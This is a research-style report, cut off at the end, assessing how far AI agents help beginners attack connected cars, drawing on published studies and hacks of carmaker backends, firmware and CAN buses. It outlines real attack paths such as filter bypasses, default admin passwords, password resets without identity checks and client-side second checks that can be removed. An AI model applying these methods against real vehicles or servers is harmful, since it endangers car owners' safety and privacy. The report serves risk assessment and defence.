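AI can also look for flaws in the control unit's source code. In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine control-unit programs in which they had planted 47 flaws. A fixed set of rules found 34 percent of the flaws. Adding language models raised that to about 70 percent, with no false alarms in programs that had no planted flaws.

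The lack of false alarms matters for beginners, who have trouble judging whether a reported flaw is real. However, the test used source code, which carmakers have but outsiders usually don't. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the accidental ones in a production car. The system also generates and replays attacks, so it could help an attacker who obtained the source code.

### False messages that avoid detection

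Some newer cars have intrusion detection systems, which watch the CAN bus for suspicious traffic. AI can help an attacker evade these systems. *GAttack* (Merola, 2025) used a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI models trained against each other. One model produces false data and the other is trained to tell it from real data, so the first gradually learns to make better imitations.

After learning the timing of normal traffic, the system produced malicious messages that a leading detector caught only 35 percent of the time, compared with at least 85 percent for other known attacks. The system didn't need the car's design details, which fits ud din and Ahmed's finding that a model trained on recorded traffic can replace confidential documents.

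This kind of AI takes more preparation to use than a chatbot. Someone has to collect suitable recordings and build and train the network, and the attacker still needs a way to send messages on the bus. A novice would be unlikely to do that alone. But a buyer might be able to use a system that a specialist had trained without understanding it, as buyers of the fake speaker did with CAN injection.

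Language models have also helped with attacks on sensors. *Forewarned is Forearmed* cites work by Begum and colleagues in which a model created false signals for a car's laser sensors, triggering emergency braking in 82 percent of attempts on a testbed. *Exploring Traffic Simulation and Cybersecurity Strategies Using Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using teams of AI agents to automate security testing in simulated traffic. Researchers can safely repeat an attack thousands of times in simulation, but this skips the work of getting signals into a real car.

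### An AI-assisted win at DEF CON

In August 2026, a team using AI agents won the Car Hacking Village competition, one of the best-known car hacking contests, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The challenges involved control units, circuit boards and actual vehicles. AUTOCRYPT (2026), the South Korean car security company that entered the team, says it finished every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available and beat 83 other teams. According to Walford (2026), in *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*, no team had done that before.

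The team ran several agents at once to look for flaws and possible ways to attack. Researchers reviewed the findings and decided what to do next. This division of work is similar to the one in Yu and colleagues' trial on office networks, where experienced testers got much further with an agent than without one.

AUTOCRYPT's win suggests that AI is useful on real automotive equipment and not just on written descriptions of it, but how much AI contributed is unclear. AUTOCRYPT was already a strong team, having come third the year before, and other teams may have used AI too. The company's announcement of the win also advertises its AI platform. A better test would give the same agents to a team of beginners, or enter the agents without any human help.

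### What the specialists supplied

Besides typing requests, the specialists in these experiments supplied equipment, information or judgement that a novice would have had to get some other way.

| Experiment | What the AI worked on | What counted as success | What specialists supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerGPT | Simulated vehicle systems | Faster attack code | The customised model and the simulation |
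| Chen and colleagues | Recorded CAN traffic | Correct answers | The recordings and the normal values for comparison |
| Pi and colleagues | Written descriptions of four cars | A grade from another AI model | The description of each car's network |
| DefenseWeaver | Designs of four real cars | Testers could carry out the attack | Makers' design data and the attack itself |
| Khule and colleagues | Diagrams of possible attacks | Scores for the test programs | Test libraries and models of control units |
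| McShane and colleagues | A diagnostic protocol | Comparison with a commercial fuzzer | The rules of the protocol |
| Petrovic and colleagues | Source code with planted flaws | Flaws found | The source code |
| AUTOCRYPT | Contest equipment and vehicles | Challenges solved | Review of findings and choice of next steps |

Some of this help is easier to replace than the rest. GARAGE's models planned just as well without their specially built knowledge base, and GPT-4.1 wrote programs that ran without AVL's library. AI therefore seems to lower the skill barrier most by supplying general knowledge of car security, which once took years to acquire.

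Information about a particular car is harder for AI to supply, because it may exist only inside the maker's company or in the car's firmware. How much an AI agent helps a novice then depends on whether it can extract that information from a device, and whether the novice can get the device. An attack on a carmaker's servers avoids most of this problem, because the attacker can send requests and see the replies without owning any part of the car.

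## How exposed are the servers and apps behind connected cars?

Servers and apps look like the easiest part of a connected car for a beginner with an AI agent to attack, because the work takes web skills and a laptop and doesn't require a car or a workbench. Studies of known flaws and several recent attacks mostly support this. But experts carried out those attacks, and some steps took them days or weeks.

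### Ordinary web flaws

Of the 245 backend flaws that Wang and colleagues collected in China, 70 percent were of four familiar kinds. In 57 cases the server gave access to data or functions without checking for permission, in 53 it leaked information, and in 31 it accepted weak passwords. Another 31 flaws allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the server expects ordinary text, and the server runs them. None of these kinds is specific to cars, and introductory courses in web security cover them all.

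Carmakers also have many servers to protect. Wang and colleagues cite an average of 5.1 cloud platforms per car. They blame part of the problem on inconsistent standards and careless handling of permissions when carmakers connect these platforms.

An attacker can target a stranger's car, but it helps to have a customer account and see what normal requests look like. Each team in the competitions first got a test car and its app to study, then had to repeat its attacks on another car of the same model without any legitimate access to it. An account is easy to get, since any owner has one and could lend it to a friend.

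Sam Curry, a security researcher, has found flaws of this kind at many carmakers. In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, he reported that a vehicle identification number (VIN), the serial number unique to each car, was enough to unlock, start and locate Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura cars over the internet. In June 2024, Curry and three others found new flaws in Kia's dealer portal. They could use a number plate to take control of a car's remote functions in about 30 seconds, according to *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate* (Paganini, 2024).

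### How many flaws are outside the car?

A University of Gothenburg study of 413 flaws, announced in October 2026, seems to show that cars' weak spots have moved to outside software. Srijita Basu and four colleagues took entries from January 2022 to September 2024 in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of reported flaws, and sorted them by the software affected. Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that external applications had the largest share at 36.2 percent, followed by chips and their embedded software at 23.5 percent and telematics at 14.8 percent.

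About 45 percent of the flaws were rated high severity, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Basu says the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, also quotes Basu as being surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

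The 36.2 percent probably doesn't measure carmakers' own servers. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025), an earlier version of the work by two of the same researchers, included software for charging, parking, fleet management, car rental, dealerships and insurance among "external" systems. If the new study kept that definition, much of the 36.2 percent comes from other companies' software. Public databases also mostly list flaws in software that many customers install, so a carmaker can fix a missing check on its own website without anyone adding an entry. The true share for carmakers' servers could therefore be higher or lower.

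The size of the shift is also uncertain. Basu and Staron counted flaws for each year from 2018, and when their figures are added up, the result depends heavily on chips.

| | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| External applications | 64 | 168 |
| Chips and embedded software | 903 | 118 |
| Everything else | 163 | 244 |
| External share of all flaws | 6% | 32% |
| External share without chips | 28% | 41% |

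The number of flaws in external applications rose, even though the second period was shorter. But most of the jump in their share, from 6 to 32 percent, came from a sharp drop in reports of chip flaws. Those reports had been unusually numerous in 2019 because of flaws in Qualcomm products. The total also depends on what counts as automotive software. For the same months, the earlier paper lists about 530 flaws and the later study lists 413.

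The types of flaw are better evidence that web skills transfer to cars. Basu and Staron's figures include ten cases of SQL injection from 2018 to 2021 and 77 from 2022 to September 2024. Someone who learned SQL injection on online shops could use it on automotive software without learning anything about cars.

None of these figures measures how often criminals attack. Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Wang and colleagues' collection gives a better idea of where carmakers' own weaknesses are, because they confirmed every flaw on a real vehicle. Backends accounted for 38 percent of those flaws, and backends, apps and charging posts together for almost half. But contestants competing for bounties had good reason to begin with the systems that were quickest to test, which may have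 skewed these shares.

### The American attack

In February 2026, Curry and Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, broke into the login systems of two carmakers and used them to unlock and start a car. They published the attack that November in *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026), which doesn't name the companies, at the companies' request.

The two began by taking apart the makers' Android apps, which anyone can download, and tracing what happened when a customer logged in. Both apps used ForgeRock, a commercial product for managing customer accounts, in almost the same way. A weakness in how one maker ran ForgeRock might therefore also exist at the other.

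ForgeRock's security guide advises companies to remove or protect the administrator console before they put the system into use, but both makers had left it in place. A filter in front of the servers blocked requests to the console from the internet. After repeated attempts, the filter also began blocking the researchers' internet address from every administrative page.

Shah wrote the same request in different ways and got different responses, which suggested that the filter and the server behind it interpreted requests differently. The pair eventually found a form that the filter let through as harmless but the server treated as a request for the console.

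The console still accepted the default password printed in its documentation. The researchers then used a built-in task scheduler to run their own programs on the server that held customer records. They changed the email address and password of a test account, logged in to the ordinary app as that customer, and unlocked and started the car with its owner standing next to it. They used only their own cars and those of consenting owners in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). Both makers fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it.

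An owner might not have noticed such an attack, because the owner's app still worked after the login details changed, and the researchers could redirect its notifications away from the owner's phone (Mascellino, 2026, *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*).

Agents have shown some of the skills this attack needed, but not all of them.

| Step | Skill it took | Closest evidence about agents |
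|---|---|---|
| Studying the apps | Reverse engineering phone apps | Models read code well, but no test used a carmaker's app |
| Recognising ForgeRock and its console | Knowledge of common business software | An agent gave Schachner and Wachter's student a list of approaches to try |
| Getting past the filter | Understanding how web servers interpret requests, and patience | In Yu and colleagues' trial, an agent found a way in after a user told it to keep looking |
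| Using the default password | Reading the manual | An agent can easily look up and try default passwords |
| Running programs on the server and taking over an account | Server administration | Claude Code completed whole chains of attack in RAND's retest |
| Unlocking and starting the car | Using the app | None needed |

This evidence is weakest on the filter, because AISI's practice networks have no defenders. An agent that makes hundreds of clumsy attempts on a real carmaker's server may be locked out before it gets any useful information. Shah had to work out what small differences between refusals meant, and a beginner watching an agent do this would have little idea whether it was making progress.

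An agent might still succeed, because trying many variations and comparing the responses is repetitive work that suits a program. Agents have also improved quickly, so they may already have skills that nobody has tried to measure. But no one seems to have published a test of an agent on a copy of a carmaker's login system with its filters running.

Shah and Curry describe studying the apps and testing the filter themselves, and they mention no AI in those steps. Their attack is evidence of how much an attacker could gain from a default password, but not of how much AI would have helped someone less skilled.

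### The Australian attack

In July 2026, Shah and Curry found a separate way into one of the makers' Australian systems. Shah had bought one of the brand's cars in 2023 and wanted to know which servers the app contacted when it unlocked the doors. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes finding an internal staff tool that was reachable from the public internet.

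The tool's login page sent every visitor the program code for the whole tool, including keys that many of its functions accepted in place of a login. Public websites in Australia make it fairly easy to get a VIN from a number plate. The tool could use a VIN to look up a customer's account details and email address, but it could not unlock the car.

The researchers then spent two weeks studying the maker's login system, which also ran on ForgeRock. This time, they found an administrator's login details for a test system in the code of another web page, and guessed that the same details would work on the live system. They spent days looking for a way past the filter that protected it. Mascellino reports that they also needed a mistake in the setup of the second login check, which asks for a code as well as a password. After that, they could take over accounts and unlock cars.

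Mascellino notes that Shah's post leaves out when the pair reported the Australian flaws and whether the maker has fixed them. The two-hour repair applies only to the American attack. Neither write-up reports malicious use or indicates whether anyone checked for it.

The Australian attack is good evidence that web skills transfer to attacks on connected cars. Shah describes a background "squarely in compromising internet-facing web applications" and needed no knowledge of control units or the CAN bus. The attack would rate as highly feasible on the car industry's scale even without AI.

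Some of the work also seems well suited to AI. Finding a password in a huge file of web code is tedious for a person, but an agent can search it in moments and explain what each part does. Developers often leave passwords in code by mistake, so an agent would probably suggest looking there, which a beginner might never think to do.

Deciding what to do after a partial success was harder. The staff tool gave the researchers plenty of personal data but no control over cars. They had to recognise that the tool's other functions wouldn't help, and that controlling the login system would let them control everything else. An attacker who only wanted the customer data could have stopped much earlier.

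### Easier ways in

Some carmakers' systems have taken much less work to break into. On 20 November 2024, Curry and Shah found a flaw in Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service, that gave them access to customer accounts and cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes starting with the customer app, using an account belonging to Curry's mother, but the app was well protected.

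Curry knew from other carmakers that employee websites can often do more than customer apps, so the pair looked for one and found Starlink's administration portal. Its code showed that anyone who knew an employee's email address could reset that employee's password without proving their identity. The researchers guessed addresses from names on LinkedIn, and the fourth was right. The portal then displayed a prompt for a second proof of identity, but only the web page enforced this check, so removing the prompt bypassed it.

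The researchers could use a customer's surname and ZIP code, or a number plate, to find a car, unlock it and see everywhere it had been started in the past year, to within five metres. They tested this on a friend's car, with permission, and the friend received no notification. They reported the flaw about a day after starting to look for employee websites, and Subaru fixed it within 24 hours.

Curry doubted that the password reset or the missing second check would be new to readers who worked in security. The account mentions searches on Google and LinkedIn and a program that guesses the names of files on a website, but it does not mention AI.

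Eaton Zveare, a researcher at the software company Harness, found a similar weakness in an unnamed carmaker's dealer portal. Red Hot Cyber's *Vulnerability in a car dealership’s online login system* (2025) reports that Zveare created an administrator account after studying the login page's code. The account gave access to more than 1,000 US dealers and could link any vehicle to a phone account, which could then unlock the vehicle. Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars* quotes Zveare as saying "only two simple API vulnerabilities blasted the doors open". The carmaker fixed them in about a week in February 2025.

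| Attack | Main weakness | Who or what it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Kia, 2024 | Flaws in a dealer portal | Cars made after 2013 with the necessary hardware |
| Subaru, 2024 | Password reset without proof of identity | Customers and connected cars in three countries |
| Unnamed maker, 2025 | Two login flaws in a dealer portal | More than 1,000 US dealers and their customers' cars |
| Two unnamed makers, United States, 2026 | Default password behind a filter | Any customer account on the affected servers |
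| One of those makers, Australia, 2026 | Administrator's login details left in web code | Customer accounts, starting from a number plate |

In four of the five cases, the researchers got in or gathered information through a system meant for staff or dealers, and in the fifth through a console for administrators. The customer apps were often better protected. A beginner who attacked only the app, because it is the part owners see, could easily conclude the car was secure.

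### Could a beginner with an agent do this?

The Subaru attack comes closest to something a beginner could do with an agent. It needed no custom software or inside knowledge. Each step also gave a clear result, such as whether an email address was valid or a new password worked, so a beginner could have told whether the agent was succeeding.

The step most likely to stop a beginner was giving up on the app and looking for employee websites. The unaided agent in Yu and colleagues' trial never made such a switch. Curry knew where else to look from years of work on other carmakers.

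That knowledge is now public, though, so a beginner could read Curry's articles and tell an agent to look for staff and dealer portals first. Published web attacks may also carry over to other carmakers better than the Jeep attack did, because web flaws are much more alike from one carmaker to the next. The American and Australian attacks involved the same commercial login product, which other companies also use. An agent that can adapt a published method to a slightly different website could therefore help a beginner get much more out of Curry's articles than they could alone.

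This argument is about what ought to be possible, and there are reasons to doubt it. These methods were public for years before AI agents became capable, and anyone with a few months of training in web security could have tried them. If hardly anyone did, lack of skill may not have been the only thing stopping them. Breaking into a carmaker's live servers is a crime that leaves records, and a beginner can't practise on a private copy of them, as they could on a second-hand control unit. The big AI companies' models may also refuse to help, as they sometimes did in RAND's trial, and an attack on a named carmaker is harder to pass off as an exercise than an attack on a practice network.

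The published attacks are also a biased sample, because researchers write about the systems they broke into, not the ones where they found nothing. Shah and Curry mention ten brands whose cars they had earlier found ways to control remotely, but they had never managed this with the two makers they attacked in 2026. A beginner who picked a carmaker at random would probably meet better defences than the published attacks suggest.

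### What an attacker can do with a fleet

Access to a carmaker's backend is powerful because it can let an attacker reach many cars. Once the researchers were inside Subaru's portal, taking over a car took about ten seconds. At that speed, someone taking over one car at a time could reach about 8,640 in a day, and a program could go faster. Nobody has demonstrated an attack on that scale. The researchers tested a handful of cars, and a carmaker might notice thousands of unusual commands and shut the attacker out of every car at once by fixing its server.

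Shah and Curry got only the powers of the owner's app, which could locate the car, lock or unlock it, and start or stop the engine remotely, but could not steer or brake. To control the steering or brakes, an attacker would have to get from the car's connected parts into its internal networks. Basu told Öz that this might be possible where the barriers between the two are too weak, but it would require knowledge of the particular car, the same requirement that made the Jeep attack so difficult.

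It is unclear whether hacking a connected car's servers or apps would give a thief any advantage over using a relay device. Unlocking the doors would help someone steal what is inside, and location data would help a gang find a particular model. But the thief would still have to go to the car, and relay devices that let a thief start it and drive it away are already on sale.

Backends are more useful to someone who wants information, and getting it takes the fewest steps. A violent former partner who knew only a Subaru owner's surname and ZIP code could have learned where that person had been all year. Sometimes no login protects the data. In December 2024, news came out that data on around 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas had been open to anyone on the internet for months, including precise locations and many owners' contact details. gHale reports that ethical hackers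 found it after a whistleblower's tip. A beginner would have needed help only to find the data and make sense of it, and current AI models are good at both.

Fixing web flaws would not remove this risk entirely, because carmakers deliberately give many employees broad access. Curry points out that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, since that is part of the job. Anyone who tricked that employee into revealing a password could do the same.

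## How far does AI help when the attacker needs the car or its parts?

Attacks on infotainment, firmware, in-car networks and keyless entry usually require someone to handle a part or get close to a vehicle, unlike attacks on a carmaker's servers. AI helps most in the middle of such an attack, by reading code and suggesting where the flaws might be. It helps much less with extracting firmware from a part or making the finished attack work on a real car.

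| Stage | What AI can supply | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the part | Advice on which part to buy | Money, or access to a car |
| Extracting its firmware | Advice on chips and tools | Bench equipment and manual skill, unless the maker's update files are available |
| Understanding the code | Most of the reading | Little, if the code isn't protected |
| Finding a flaw | A long list of suspects | A device to test them on |
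| Making the attack reliable | Repeated attempts and corrections | More tests on hardware, and sometimes an expert |
| Reaching a safety function | Help with decoding messages and studying the gateway | A car to test on, and sometimes secret keys |

### Getting the firmware out

Buying a second-hand dashboard unit takes no expertise, and an attacker can find out from a chatbot which one to look for. Extracting the firmware is harder. In *No Spec, No Problem*, Aznarez and Borgogno (2026) describe taking apart a vape with a touchscreen and Bluetooth. Its firmware was inside the main chip instead of in separate memory, so they had to build a small circuit to extract it. An AI model might have helped design the circuit, but a person would still have had to build and connect it.

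AI agents can direct this kind of physical work. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for flaws in the firmware of small commercial devices. To check a suspected Bluetooth flaw, an agent asked the researchers to buy a device that records Bluetooth traffic, and recommended brands and models. The researchers also had to handle the hardware while the agent installed software.

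A beginner could do much of that, since buying a gadget and plugging it in take little skill. But the researchers also set up the emulated or physical devices the agent could use to test its ideas, and a beginner might not manage that even with instructions.

Some attackers can skip extraction because carmakers publish certain updates as files that owners install from a USB stick, and copies circulate on owners' forums. If the maker hasn't encrypted the file, an agent can start reading it straight away.

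### Reading compiled code

Firmware is usually machine code, which is very hard for people to read. A decompiler turns it into something closer to the original program. Bajaj and colleagues found that language models were also poor at finding flaws in machine code until a decompiler had converted it. But agents can run the decompiler themselves. In one experiment, the researchers forgot to start the decompiler, and the agent used a simpler tool and still found problems.

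Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) gives some of the most recent success rates. Specialists wrote 19 new programs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and compiled them in different ways to make 262 test cases. For each case, an agent had to complete six tasks that tested whether it understood the program. The table gives the share of cases in which each of the two best models completed all six.

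| Type of program | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 83% | 67% |
| Network protocols | 66% | 38% |
| File formats | 44% | 6% |
| Malware | 8% | 0% |
| Games | 0% | 0% |

The firmware results come from only six cases, and five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36 to over 99 percent. The firmware also seems to have had none of the protections that Vals AI added to many of the other programs, such as scrambled code and encrypted text, so it may have been easier to read. Four of the successful runs cost between $13 and $27 each, which a hobbyist could afford.

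Finding malicious code is a different test from explaining what a program does. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors (secret ways in) inside network software and asked AI agents to find them without the source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that the best models found 49 percent. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also raised false alarms on 17 percent of the clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46 percent and raised no false alarms, so it might be the better choice for a beginner.

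Unusual processors, such as the vape's chip, used to be a serious obstacle because standard decompilers don't support them. Aznarez and Borgogno's system worked out the chip's instructions in about two and a half hours, for roughly $25, and made the firmware readable. Another researcher had spent weeks on the same family of chips by hand.

Language models did only part of that work. They were good at interpreting instructions but often got wrong what particular bits stood for, so the researchers used ordinary programs for the numerical work. On a well-documented processor, about 91 percent of the work needed no AI calls. The system also relied on a tool from the chip's maker that listed each instruction beside its name. A beginner could now use the published system, but experts had to design it.

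The best evidence on beginners is *Decompiling the synergy* (2026), for which Basque, Doria and colleagues watched 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineer two programs for a total of 109 hours. Yu and colleagues cited this study on how the benefit of AI varies with expertise. According to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), participants used AI through an add-on to their decompiler, with GPT-4o as the default model. The study is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 agent that reads the code by itself.

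Carmakers could respond by making code harder to read. A customer told the security company Quarkslab that AI had made such protection pointless. Quarkslab experimented for a couple of weeks, and its *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* called the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong either". Vals AI's results also suggest that protection still helps, as the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved. Better models will probably weaken this defence, because the file contains everything they need.

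### Telling real flaws from false ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, built a system in which agents create further agents to follow up leads in firmware. It inspected about 2.3 times as many files as earlier agent systems and raised about 5.6 times as many alerts. An alert is only a suspicion, so the extra alerts may just give a beginner more false leads to check.

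When Bajaj and colleagues simply asked an agent to point out vulnerabilities in firmware, many of its answers were wrong and hard to check. They had better results with a narrower job, in which an agent identified the open-source software in the firmware, looked up that software's known flaws, and checked whether the device still had them. Devices often contain old copies of such software without later fixes.

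Shared software can also make one discovery useful against many cars. Bajaj and colleagues cite flaws in BlueSDK, a Bluetooth package used in 350 million cars. The flaws let an attacker run code after a single action by the user. Someone with an AI agent could check whether a particular dashboard unit contained an outdated copy of BlueSDK, but they would still have to get within Bluetooth range of a target.

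Testing on a device can correct an agent's mistakes. One agent reported that a product used blank encryption keys for Bluetooth, a serious flaw if true. When the researchers insisted on a test, the recorded traffic showed that the product never used that part of the code, and the agent withdrew its claim. A beginner could learn to always demand a test, but they would need the device and the recording equipment.

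Turning a real flaw into a working attack can take further expertise. Bajaj and colleagues used an agent to attack the Linux kernel, which many dashboard units use. The kernel's built-in protection stopped the attack, and the agent failed to get around it in two days. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking component could delay a crucial step, and the agent did most of the remaining work.

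The paper used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models had surpassed it by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, and they may be able to do the same without the expert's hint.

### What experts managed at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest in Tokyo that pays for zero-days in car technology, is a useful measure of expert work on hardware. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* that contestants demonstrated 37 zero-days and won $516,500 on the first day of the January 2026 contest. By the end of the third day, the totals were 76 zero-days and $1,047,000, or about $13,800 per zero-day.

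Of the record 73 entries that Childs announced, the daily results list 72.

| Target | Attempts listed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard units sold for fitting to existing cars | 35 | 3 |
| Charging stations | 35 | 5 |
| Tesla infotainment | 1 | 0 |
| Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars | 1 | 0 |

The contest is therefore much better evidence about radios and chargers than about whole cars. Even the Tesla target was a bench unit, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025). The French security firm Synacktiv won $35,000 for combining two flaws to take over the Tesla infotainment system through a USB connection.

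Contestants could have earned far more by attacking systems closer to the car's controls. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Gears Up* lists Tesla's gateway, telematics unit and Autopilot driver-assistance system among the targets. SecurityWeek reported a top prize of $500,000 for remotely gaining unrestricted access to Autopilot. The results list no attempt on any of the three. This suggests the targets were hard even for experts, although some teams may have preferred to pursue several easier prizes.

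In all eight failures, the team ran out of time or attempts. Childs reports that two of them were AUTOCRYPT's attempts on chargers. Seven months later, the company won the DEF CON car hacking contest with the help of AI agents. Finding a flaw evidently doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on demand. An agent can rewrite an attack after every failed test, but it needs a device to test on, and a thief or saboteur may get only one chance at the target.

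Many of the flaws can't have been extremely hard to find. Of the 64 successful attempts, 30 involved at least one flaw that was already known or that another contestant had used. Some flaws were basic mistakes, such as a password built into the software or a function that should not have been exposed. An AI agent could plausibly find flaws like these for a beginner who had bought the same radio.

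Zero Day Initiative's prizes also depended on physical access. Contestants could attack a fast charger with its door closed or with the door open and its internal connections exposed. The first success earned $60,000 with the door closed and $40,000 with it open. AI could help an attacker study an open charger in a workshop, but on the street the attacker would still have to find a way in from outside.

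The published results don't record who used AI. The nearest evidence comes from the organiser's general hacking contest in May 2026, described in Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Its author asked contestants about AI in the sessions where they disclosed flaws in AI products, and all of them had used it somewhere:

- Nearly everyone used it to write the required report.
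- Many used agents to look for flaws, and everyone complained of frequent false alarms at this stage.
- Some used it mainly to develop the attack, especially to hide it from security software.

None of these contestants was attacking a car, and all were skilled enough to throw out the false alarms. The author also found that an agent would help until the attack was nearly finished and then flag the conversation as a possible policy breach. A beginner would be less able to finish the attack alone.

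### Decoding a car's messages

Carmakers don't publish the meaning of most messages on the CAN bus. *The Simple Complexity of Reverse Engineering a Vehicle CAN Bus* (Bolarinwa and Peters, 2026) explains that the basic decoding methods are the same for all vehicles but need adapting to each one. Miller and Valasek spent a year doing this work on two cars.

An AI agent can now do some CAN bus reverse engineering in minutes. In *AI CAN Bus Reverse Engineering [Claude Code]*, Falch gave Claude Code recordings of CAN traffic from several cars. The agent ran programs that searched for values that rose and fell with something already known, such as the car's speed. It did not write a long explanation of the raw data, which small models had handled badly in Chen and colleagues' test. It decoded the speed and engine speed of a 2010 Mercedes in under five minutes.

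The method requires something to compare the messages with. For an Opel Astra, Falch taped a phone in front of the dashboard and filmed the speedometer during a ten-minute drive. The agent read the speeds from the video and found the matching messages. It took five to ten minutes per signal, and Falch estimates that the method cuts the time needed by more than 95 percent.

Falch expects people with "minimal expertise" to decode over 90 percent of signals if they have a good reference. That is a guess, and Falch's company sells the device used to record the traffic. Falch also knew the right answers while developing the system. In a test on a Hyundai, the agent found no match for several values, including air pressure and battery voltage, though some may not have been in the traffic.

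The agent's decoded speed for the Opel was about 7 percent too high because it had matched the messages to the speedometer, and speedometers are designed to overstate speed. A beginner could easily have missed this error.

Being able to read a message also isn't enough to control the car. A message that reports the speed, for example, can't be used to change it. To make a control unit act, an attacker has to find the right command and reproduce any counter or checksum sent with it, and Falch's system ignored counters and checksums as irrelevant. Better agents could probably work them out from recordings and firmware. Somebody would still have to connect equipment to the car and operate the car while the messages are recorded, so AI can only partly overcome the obstacle of undocumented messages.

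### Owners who use AI on their own cars

The clearest first-hand accounts come from people who already knew something, so they are limited evidence of how much of this a beginner can do. One driver used Claude and a decompiler to study a car and its diagnostic tools while tracing a fuel-pump fault. The work succeeded after a week, but the driver had to question the AI's theories and give it what they called knowledgeable coaching. In the same online discussion, someone described correcting Claude when it said that encrypted messages on the CAN bus had come from Wi-Fi, an explanation a complete beginner might have accepted.

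A widely discussed hack of a Honda radio in June 2026 is weaker evidence that AI helps attackers than it may seem. The owner of a 2021 Civic found that its dashboard unit would accept altered software from a USB stick, but had been studying the unit for three years and didn't credit AI with the discovery. AI did write at least part of one side project, and the owner published tools that convert the car's software into a form that other people can ask a language model about.

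Those tools may matter more for beginners than the discovery itself. One prepares an update that the unit will accept, so the user doesn't have to understand the update format. An attacker would still need to get inside the car, and several people in the discussion pointed out that hiding a microphone or tracker there would be easier.

People have had similar success with other electronics. Hacker News user jzemeocala expected an undocumented synthesizer format to be extremely hard to work out, but had a working program on the first night with Claude's guidance. Willison (2026) reports hearing many such stories about devices in people's homes, and argues that experienced programmers could always have done this work but that it rarely seemed worth the effort before agents. If the main effect on cars is also to make the work seem worth the effort, more people with some technical background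 will try it, and complete beginners will account for only part of the increase.

### Secret keys and gateways

A control unit can reject any software or message that lacks proof of its origin, which the maker creates with a secret key. If the maker has done this properly, a better AI model doesn't help an attacker much. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years even at a trillion guesses per second. An AI model could help only by finding a weakness in the method or a place where the maker failed to protect the key.

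Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Honda's unit checked for a signature, but it accepted one made with a test key that anyone can look up. Firmware may also contain a key or the formula that produces one, and an agent that can read the code can look for both. If the key is in a protected chip instead, the attacker needs laboratory equipment to attack the chip.

AI helps even less with keyless entry, because relay devices are already on sale and work without breaking any encryption. An agent might help a designer find a weakness in an older code system, but somebody would first have to record the signals with radio equipment near a car or key.

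Gateways are a less certain obstacle, because they can have flaws. WardsAuto reported on a test by the car security company PlaxidityX, in which two researchers took eight working days to take over an electric car that was about to go into production. They started with a weak Wi-Fi password, reached the central gateway and replaced some of its software. They could then interfere with safety-critical functions while the car was moving.

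WardsAuto doesn't mention AI, so the test shows what two experts could do with a car to work on. It also shows that getting from the outside of a car to its controls no longer has to take years. Much of the work was reading software and recovering passwords from it, which agents do increasingly well. A novice with a capable agent might therefore get through a badly protected gateway, but no model can send a command through a gateway that is designed to block it and has no flaw to exploit.

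### Mistakes that disable the part

Errors are harder to undo on hardware than on a website. An agent that sends a server a bad request usually gets an error message and can try again, but if it installs the wrong firmware on a control unit, the unit may never start again. The Civic owner warned that even a small version mismatch could leave the dashboard unit restarting endlessly. A beginner who follows an agent's confident but wrong advice may have to buy another part.

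AI can sometimes help repair the damage from a user's mistake. Another user, replying to jzemeocala, described disabling a digital piano by installing the wrong file. Claude checked the piano for signs that it still worked, then took apart the maker's phone app and found the key that protected the piano's firmware updates. With that kind of help, fewer beginners may give up after their first mistake.

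Attackers could avoid many of these losses by running the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device on an ordinary computer, where repeated crashes do no damage. Setting one up takes a lot of work, but Bajaj and colleagues expect agents to become useful for this. That would let a beginner with only a firmware file do much of the testing that now needs hardware. But an emulator can't reproduce every part of a car, and the final attempt has to be on a real one, which could stop working. PlaxidityX's experts had to reset the battery completely before their test car would work again.

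## Have real attackers used AI against carmakers?

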